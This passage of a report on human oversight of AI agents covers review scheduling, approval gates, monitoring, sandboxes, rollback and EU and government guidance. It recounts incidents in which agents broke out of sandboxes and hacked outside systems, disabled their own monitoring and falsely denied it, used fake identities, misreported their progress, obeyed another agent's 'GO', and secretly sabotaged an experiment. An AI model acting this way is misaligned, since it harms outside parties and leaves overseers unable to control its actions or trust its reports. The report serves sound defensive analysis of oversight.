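Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 per cent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review for only 29.6 per cent, because its confidence better predicted when it was wrong. The published figures imply that about 84 per cent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, against about 78 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

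Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review cases in this study. They assumed that human review would succeed 90 per cent of the time, so no arrangement could be more than 90 per cent reliable. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed a person for more than nine cases in ten. They also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still meet the 76 per cent target, which was 68 per cent for Sonnet 5 and about 80 per cent for GPT-5.4. An agent whose confidence is less informative needs more reliable reviewers as well as more of their time.

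Some of the differences between systems come from how fine-grained their confidence scores are. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and it met the standard only when every case was sent to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence was more informative, but it needed almost twice as much review (61.9 against 33.9 per cent) because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 might therefore be larger or smaller at another target.

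When one person runs several agents, each question also delays the other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search for the information, work on other parts of its task or wait. It can also ask the person, who answers at most one question per period and is sometimes away. Each failed search lowers the chance that the next will succeed. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25 per cent chance of success, the second 17 per cent and the third 10 per cent.

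An agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, because it can carry on while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no method that scores each agent separately is always optimal. Wang and colleagues propose a rule based on estimates of how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. In the model, the person's answers are always correct, so it accounts for time spent waiting for a tired person but not for mistakes that person might make.

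### How far apart to space reviews

People also look in on long jobs to check that the work is what they wanted. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when to do this if there is time for only a few reviews. In their model, an agent builds something in *T* stages and a person reviews it after *K* of them. The person knows what they want but cannot write it all down at the start. At each review they read everything so far, and the agent revises it. The best schedule *S* minimises:

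*J*(*S*) = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> (*w*<sub>t</sub> − *Z*<sub>t</sub>)²] + Σ<sub>k</sub> *c*(*s*<sub>k</sub>)

Here *Z*<sub>t</sub> is what the person wanted from stage *t*, *w*<sub>t</sub> is what the agent finally delivers for it, and *c*(*s*<sub>k</sub>) is the cost of a review after stage *s*<sub>k</sub>. The first sum measures how far the result is from what the person intended. Luo and Ding make five assumptions:

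- What the person wants from later stages does not depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts.
- The expected error in a new draft, ρ(*r*), depends only on *r*, the number of stages since the last review.
- ρ(*r*) increases with *r*, so the agent drifts further off course the longer it works alone.
- A review reduces the error in the stages since the previous review to a fixed fraction κ of what it was. Stages after the last review keep their full error.
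- Later reviews cost more, because there is more to read.

From these they prove that the gaps leading up to each review should never shrink as the work proceeds. They call this the nonuniformity principle. If reviews cost nothing, the gaps should be equal or differ by at most one stage. If the cost rises steeply enough with each stage, all the reviews should come at the very beginning.

For example, if a workflow has nine stages and two reviews, with κ = 0.5, ρ(*r*) = *r* and *c*(*s*) = 0.5*s*, a gap of three stages before a review adds 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 3 to the error.

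| Reviews after stages | Gaps before reviews | Error in reviewed stages | Error after last review | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 3, 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.5 + 3.5 = 5 | 16 |
| 3 and 6 | 3, 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 and 7 | 4, 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 | 16.5 |

Reviewing after stages 3 and 7 is the best possible schedule. With no reviews, the total would be 45. The principle does not cover the stretch after the last review, which here is only two stages long.

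The first and last rows show why the principle holds. They contain the same two gaps in the opposite order, so the errors are identical, but putting the shorter gap first makes the first review earlier and therefore less burdensome. The same swap improves any schedule in which a longer gap comes right before a shorter one.

The result therefore depends on later reviews taking more effort. If every review took the same effort, reviews at 3 and 7 would tie with reviews at 4 and 7. If a developer reads only the changes since the last review, as people often do with code, the effort depends on the length of the gap. Swapping two gaps would then save nothing, and the argument for putting the shorter one first would no longer hold.

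Luo and Ding ran two experiments, each with ten stages and three reviews. In one, an agent wrote the related-work sections of 40 machine-learning papers. In the other, it built ten web pages. AI models played the human reviewer and scored the results out of 10. Luo and Ding measured reviewing effort as the amount of text read in the first experiment, and as the sum of the reviewed stages' numbers in the second.

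| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Related work: cost | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any review was much better than none. Three late reviews, after stages 7, 8 and 9, cost 60 per cent more than the best schedule for related work and gave almost the same quality. For web pages, they cost more than twice as much and gave worse quality.

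The experiments are weaker evidence for the principle itself. The schedule that Luo and Ding call uniform, with reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8, has gaps of 2, 3 and 3, so it also satisfies the principle, and only the late schedule breaks it. In both experiments, the best schedule's lead in quality over the uniform schedule was smaller than the standard errors. Luo and Ding also write that the related-work results inspired the principle, so those results cannot independently test it.

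### Early reviews for direction, late gates for harm

Luo and Ding's model assumes that the agent can revise earlier work after a review. That holds for a draft or an unpublished web page. Once the agent has sent an email, κ is effectively 1, and a later review achieves nothing. Their result therefore applies to keeping work on course, and preventing irreversible harm needs a different rule.

Evidence from failed runs supports early reviews for a reason their model leaves out. In the 95 runs examined by Wang and colleagues, mistakes tended to enter early, but the median gap between a mistake and its visible effect was 67 per cent of the run, so someone who waits for a sign of trouble will often see it only when most of the work is done. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it.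 A person reading the record early might have noticed the contradiction and acted. However, an AI did the labelling, and the sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often such a review would interrupt work that was going well.

A human decision meant to prevent harm should come just before the irreversible step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that human attention should be concentrated before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where the action affects people other than the user. Asking for approval much earlier is less reliable because the person is approving an intention, and the details may change before the agent acts.

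Suppose a company asks an agent to email every customer affected by a billing error. An early review, after the agent has picked out the first few customers, can reveal that the agent has misunderstood which error the company meant, which could save hours of work. An approval gate just before sending can show the final text and the number of recipients, and may catch a list that has grown from 300 people to 30,000. Because neither check replaces the other, a company with time for only two decisions would do better to use one of each than to hold two early reviews or approve two batches of emails.

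Outsiders can rarely tell whether a product puts its checkpoints in the right place. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed controls on the agent's use of tools, but only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so typical product pages may reveal even less. Companies may also have controls that they don't describe publicly.

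### Where the calculation breaks down

The model needs a value for *p*, which nobody knows for a particular action. Checking a random sample of the actions that the automated reviewer let through would help little. In the worked example, 1.7 dangerous actions remain among about 9,950. A random sample of 500 would contain at least one of them only about 8 per cent of the time, and the person checking might miss it. Systems that learn from their reviewers have a related problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies software that gets feedback only on the cases it sends to an expert, and only after a delay. Such software may never learn which other cases it should have sent.

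The other quantities are easier to estimate. A company can estimate *h* by planting harmless test requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, along with records of how long people take to approve and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If people approve without looking, an agent that officially needs approval is more autonomous than its description suggests. For *L*, a developer usually knows that sending a payment is harder to undo than editing a file. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions in its API sample were irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 actions would be irreversible, and a team could ask about all of them without knowing *p* for any.

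The model also treats each action separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might read a list of customers, summarise it and later post the summary in a channel that outsiders can see. Each action may look acceptable by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A gate before the last step helps only if the prompt shows where the summary came from.

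Finally, the model assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it expects a review. In one test scenario that Anthropic describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an AI experiment it objected to, and disclosed this only when asked directly. If an agent can predict which steps a person will see, it may take harmful actions at the other steps instead, and a low value of *p* at the gates would make the workflow look safer than it is.

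Keeping some reviews unpredictable would make this harder. But if a person checks 5 per cent of the remaining actions at random and recognises 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, the chance of catching a given dangerous action is about 0.7 per cent. If an agent took a hundred such actions, the chance of catching at least one would be about 49 per cent. Random checks might therefore expose an agent that misbehaves often, but they would almost certainly miss a single dangerous action.

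## Harm that arises between the decision points

An approval gate stops only the actions it covers, so someone has to foresee which actions need approval. Harm can still come from a step that nobody thought to gate, or from several steps that each look routine. This is the main objection to concentrating oversight on a few decisions.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs, describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner over the company chat where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Using its administrator rights in the chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. It never copied the code or restored the account's name.

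Only the new name and the message changed anything outside the agent. A rule could require approval for changes to user accounts, but someone would have to foresee that a question about stored code might lead to one. The task included sending a chat message, so a person approving it would have had to notice that it was going to the wrong colleague.

### Where errors enter long runs

To find out where such errors begin, Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most runs were attempts to answer research questions. For each run, the model noted the earliest fault that led to the final failure.

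In 42 per cent of the runs, that fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26 per cent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a check it had never run. In 11 per cent, it misread or ignored something it had seen.

Even with hindsight, people often pick a step after the original error as the decisive one. Human labellers had already marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the runs. In 37 of these, the fault that Wang and colleagues identified came earlier, usually as a wrong assumption in a plan or a list of facts. A person who reviews only the step that looks most important may therefore be approving an action that follows sensibly from an earlier error.

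An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the system changed its next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

The AI model also judged which kinds of control could have both detected the fault and acted on it. More than one kind could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
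|---|---|
| An independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A task contract that fixes the goal and permissions at the start | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against its surroundings before it acts | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that stall | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules enforced while the agent runs | 32% |

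In an AI model's ratings, human review was never the most direct control. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the ratings are opinions about what might have worked. The agents changed nothing on shared or outside systems in 92 of the 95 runs, so the study is better evidence about why agents fail at tasks than about how they harm other people.

### Five incidents in which agents exceeded their task

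Several organisations have disclosed cases in which agents reached outside systems or weakened their own monitoring. One of these organisations is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Incident | What people had decided beforehand | Step that needed a gate | Would a reasonable rule have put one there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | To test hacking skills in a sandbox with no direct internet access | Using strangers' credentials on an outside service | Probably not, since the sandbox should have had no way out |
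| Agents in an AISI test target a real software project (July 2026) | To give the agents internet access | Publishing code and contacting strangers | Yes |
| An Anthropic security test reaches the real internet | To run what they took for a simulation | Contacting a real system | No, since the target should not have been real |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal (June 2026) | To set a health research task | Opening non-public files | Only if software could tell which files were public |
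| OpenAI's agents weaken their monitoring (October 2026) | To set ordinary coding jobs | Changing anything that monitors the agent | Yes |

The first three happened during security tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so they do not show how often agents behave like this in ordinary work. Cases where a gate prevented harm are also less likely to become public.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. The sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that should have worked separately left each other notes on this service, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Expecting to find solutions on Hugging Face, they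 broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July using login credentials they had found exposed online.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, from which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Reviewing each of those events for ten seconds would have taken a person about 47 hours.

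Some of the early steps would have looked routine. In May, agents left their first notes on the package service without breaking in, because OpenAI had given them credentials for it. A team that believes its sandbox is closed also has little reason to write a rule about logging in to other companies' systems.

An automated reviewer doesn't need such a specific rule. OpenAI later tested Codex's reviewer on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and recommends the same reviewer to its customers.

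The actions described in AISI's *Incident Report* would have been easier to put behind human approval. The report covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it.

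AISI had allowed the agents internet access to download tools and had not told them to leave real people alone. A reasonable rule, "Ask before publishing or sending anything outside the test", would have covered the worst of this behaviour.

The approval gate that stopped the malicious code belonged to the target, where a human maintainer refused the pull request. Maintainers know their own project and expect some bad submissions from strangers, which may explain why this one did better than most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

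In Anthropic's case, even a careful reviewer might have approved the harmful step. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the open internet. A reviewer who also believed the target was simulated would have had no reason to refuse the attack. It would have been more useful to check earlier whether the test environment was closed.

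*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the Medicare agent was working on a health research task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it got into a statistics portal and accessed both public and non-public files. Many permission rules let agents read without asking, and a research agent should be looking up health statistics. To require approval for the harmful part, the harness would have had to detect when the agent moved from published files to ones the government had not meant to share.

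In late September, about three months after the Medicare breach, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said that the OpenAI agent was not believed to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays and worries within the government.

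The October cases began with routine instructions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that in the other case, an agent instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, and had no satisfying explanation.

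A company can easily foresee that it won't want agents to change their own monitoring. Enforcing a rule against this is harder when the change is a small part of a large coding job, because the harness has to detect what the code does. Asking the agent is also unreliable, as the false denial showed.

### Monitoring the whole run

With continuous monitoring, nobody has to predict which step will be dangerous. A monitor, often another AI model, reads the record of the agent's work and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It can also connect steps that look harmless on their own. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees the lack of monitoring as the common failure in the recent test incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

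Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI monitored many of its main training runs and a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not the security tests. The monitoring covered the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate is retrospective, and a monitor running in July might have reacted later. For its investigation, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, and some of that improvement may have carried over to the current system.

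The alerts that eventually exposed the agents came from general security tools. OpenAI's came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

At AISI, general monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

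OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other work with tools. This monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI also paused some training after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The pause also gave it time to improve its sandboxes and test its models' behaviour, so the delay isn't due to monitoring alone.

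Monitors also miss things. In Sun and colleagues' test on real coding sessions, the best model scored only about 0.52 out of 1 at identifying the decisions that users later objected to, even with the evidence organised for it. Some of these decisions were wrong only because of what the user wanted. In one example, an agent's clean-up would have deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep. A monitor will probably do better at spotting a break-in, which looks suspicious whoever the user is.

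The October cases also suggest that if an agent can change the software that monitors it, the monitor may stop working when it is needed. An organisation therefore needs to keep both the monitor and the permission to change it out of the agent's control.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox or narrow permissions can stop an action before it has any effect, even if no one foresaw the action. In a separate analysis of its security tests, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. One attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but AISI believes it could have succeeded if the test infrastructure had been less secure. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so using a more capable model does not justify relaxing the restrictions.

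These restrictions also limit the work an agent can do. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot look things up or install some of the software it needs. Each exception made for useful work is a possible way out, as the package service was for OpenAI's agents.

Too little access can also cause trouble. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach from its sandbox. It spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to break into the package service. In the July incident, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

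AISI found a similar problem in its test, where a misconfigured prompt in some runs led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible. Anyone who restricts an agent should also check that it can still do its job.

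An agent can get out of a sandbox through an unknown flaw or a wrong setting. OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so a single failure should not let an agent out. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test the barriers regularly. A similar test might have revealed the mistaken internet connection in Anthropic's case.

People still set these limits, but they do so before the run, when they can take their time. AISI used to allow internet access by default in these tests. It now wants staff to justify that access each time, which adds a human decision before the agent starts to act.

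### Forbidding some actions outright

A prohibition requires no human attention while the agent works. It can be a written instruction to the agent or a block that the harness enforces. Instructions are easy to write and can make a large difference. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness. Because the harness changed too, the instructions may not explain the whole drop.

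An agent can also recognise a limit and still cross it. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent reasoned that it should not harm outside systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" in the shared notes, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. If only a person's approval should count, the harness has to check who gave it.

An enforced block doesn't rely on the agent's judgment, but someone has to name the forbidden action in advance, as with a gate. In the study of failed runs, rules enforced during the run could have addressed 32 per cent of failures, compared with 67 per cent for a task contract. This suggests a clear statement of the task, with the permissions it needs, may prevent more errors than a list of forbidden actions.

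Blocks work best for the few things an agent should never do, such as altering its own monitoring. Because the answer should always be no, asking a person to approve these actions only adds the risk that they say yes. For actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as deleting old files, a complete ban also prevents useful work.

### Undoing the damage

Backups and rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) can repair damage no matter which step caused it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the longer that takes, the more good work the rollback may also remove.

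Rollback can also leave the cause of an error in place. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

Something similar happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked a route the agents had exploited and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' notes. It resumed the security tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange notes and reach the internet. The agents still had the same unsolved tasks and still tended to look for answers outside the test.

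The clean-up after 19 July was larger. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began rebuilding a whole computing cluster. It also stopped all use of the internal research model that had driven most of the break-in.

None of this could undo the exposure of Hugging Face's private data. Rollback can also cause new harm. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments.

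Public descriptions of agents explain how systems record actions much more often than how to reverse them. Of the 63 papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly showed a record of the agent's actions, while only 2 clearly showed a means of recovery. They argue that a detailed log can shift the work of checking onto users when it is too late to intervene.

### Alerts also need someone to judge them

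Supporters of approval gates can reply that monitoring still requires a human decision. A person who receives an alert, like one who receives an approval request, has to judge what an agent is doing and may get it wrong.

OpenAI's security tools raised two alerts before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff investigated the first, on 27 June, and linked the activity to a security test in which agents were exchanging messages through the package service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The second alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later.

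Staff therefore had at least two chances to stop the tests for longer. They also lacked information that colleagues had. In late May, another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders handling the July alert did not realise how much this mattered. Deciding more carefully might have prevented the break-in, but only if the people making the two decisions had known what happened in between.

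Monitoring everything can also produce a lot of alerts. Suppose a company monitors a million runs, 10 of which involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of those runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others would raise 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If each took half an hour to investigate, staff would spend about 500 hours on them. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real, and the research on rare targets suggests that people would dismiss some of the real ones too.

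OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

This makes the alert more like an approval gate, since the work eventually stops unless someone finds a good reason to continue. The monitor triggers the gate during the run, so nobody has to predict the dangerous step. False alarms become more disruptive, because each one that staff cannot resolve in time interrupts legitimate work.

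The agent can also keep working while staff investigate. Half an hour can be too long, because an attack can go from initial access to control of a network within minutes. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases automatically, and people would then decide whether to restart them.

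## What law and official guidance ask of human approval

So far, the companies that build and use agents have mostly decided for themselves when an agent must wait for a person. The European Union now has a law on human oversight that will cover some agents, and in 2026 several governments published guidance specifically for agents.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that shortlists job applicants would probably count, while one that fixes failing tests for an online shop would not. Under the text as amended in July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for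 the deploying organisation to add, or do both, but the safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
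- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 mostly requires that people can supervise a system, which may work without prior approval until someone intervenes. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, even though a false match there could do great harm.

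Article 14 might still require some approvals indirectly. Overseers must be able to override an output "in any particular situation", but if an agent emails a rejection to an applicant as soon as it decides, nobody has time to override it. The simplest way to comply would be to make the agent wait. The stop button also needs careful design, because halting an agent while it is moving records between two databases could leave the system in an unsafe state, with some records in both databases and others in neither.

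The AI Act is unusual among laws in mentioning automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the legal implications, including the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. Awareness of the bias is a modest requirement, since even experts become complacent. A warning in the provider's manual might not make anyone read more carefully.

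Providers do not have to comply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. The delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards first, so they still have little guidance on what counts as effective oversight of an agent.

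### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the most detailed advice on when to ask. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which can include:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could create legal liability
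- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain amount

In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. For 60 per cent of requests, including password resets and requests for access, the agent acts without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the outcome, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

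Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If a company gives access to the wrong employee, withdrawing it doesn't undo what the employee has already read. The employee who asked for the access is also a poor judge of whether the company should have granted it.

IMDA advises organisations to check whether approvals are working, for example by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve requests without checking them, but it could also mean that few requests were dangerous, so organisations would learn more by planting test requests.

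The framework also recommends keeping requests short and clear. Tencent's coding agent, for instance, explains complex commands in plain language. This should help with commands that few users can read, but users then depend on the explanation. Google DeepMind anticipates attacks in which an agent shows reviewers harmless-looking summaries (cited in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A harness could reduce that risk by showing facts it has checked itself, such as which files a command will change.

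The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) give more cautious advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Within those tasks, a person should approve any high-impact action in advance, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The harness should also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

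One of its scenarios shows why logs get special treatment. A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, which investigators would need as evidence.

Some of this advice would be hard to follow literally. A coding agent sends data out of the network whenever it looks something up online, and a prompt for every lookup would bring back approval fatigue. A team could instead require approval only for destinations that are not on a preapproved list.

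The Five Eyes agencies also advise that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is needed. A fixed "ask" rule in Claude Code clearly follows this advice. It is less clear whether auto mode does, because people write the classifier's rules but a model decides whether each action falls under them. The agencies recommend a second agent to check new tasks against policy, so they don't object to automated review itself. They seem to want it in addition to human approval for high-stakes actions.

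The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out priorities for AI safety research and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing agents notes that people cannot approve every action in a long task. Its principle on human oversight therefore calls for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", matched to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. These can include approval during the run, live monitoring, reviewing actions in batches and AI-assisted oversight.

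The Consensus also recommends graduated autonomy, in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. However, it takes a long record to show that serious harm is rare. If an agent has taken *n* similar actions without causing serious harm, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate of harm is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean payments, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean payments, assuming someone would have noticed any that went wrong. An update to the model could also make the old record less relevant.

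| Document | Status | What needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Acting on a remote biometric match (two people); no other action by name |
| IMDA | Advice | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user adds |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Advice | High-impact actions, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records; any deletion of logs |
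| Bengio and colleagues | Advice | No fixed list; depends on risk, reversibility, sensitivity and the agent's record |

These differences affect which actions need approval. If a company's agent is about to email 30,000 customers about a billing error, under IMDA's framework the email would go to a person for approval because it can't be recalled once sent. The same is probably true under the Five Eyes guidance, given the impact of a mistake. Under the Singapore Consensus, the company might skip the approval if the agent had sent many such emails without trouble. Article 14 would not apply, because a billing email is not a high-risk use.

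### Why a person might have to decide even if software judges better

The usual argument for human approval is that a person will catch mistakes. Another is that a person should make certain decisions because someone must be answerable to those affected, which applies even if software would catch more mistakes.

Suppose a company's software wrongly rejects 20 of every 1,000 qualified job applicants, while its recruiters would wrongly reject 40. If the law requires a recruiter to decide, another 20 qualified applicants in every 1,000 are wrongly rejected. In return, each applicant gets a decision from someone who can explain it, reconsider it based on facts the application form did not cover, and face consequences for deciding badly. Software can also produce an explanation, but nobody can discipline it or expect it to make amends.

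Some companies already reserve such decisions for people. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, told IMDA that it keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection so that recruiters and hiring managers make the consequential decisions.

A person can arguably be answerable for a decision they didn't make. IMDA holds organisations accountable for what their agents do, whether or not anyone approved each action. A court can order a company to pay compensation, and the company can dismiss the manager who chose the software. But if nobody considered a particular applicant, nobody at the company can explain from their own judgment why that applicant was unsuccessful.

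The argument is therefore strongest for decisions about people who are owed reasons, such as applicants, patients and suspects. It gives little support for requiring human approval of most agent actions. Nobody is owed a human decision about a shell command, and the reason to ask before deleting a database is to prevent data loss. The argument also holds only if the approver has actually judged the case. A recruiter who approves a ranking without understanding it cannot explain the result any better than the software can.

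### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

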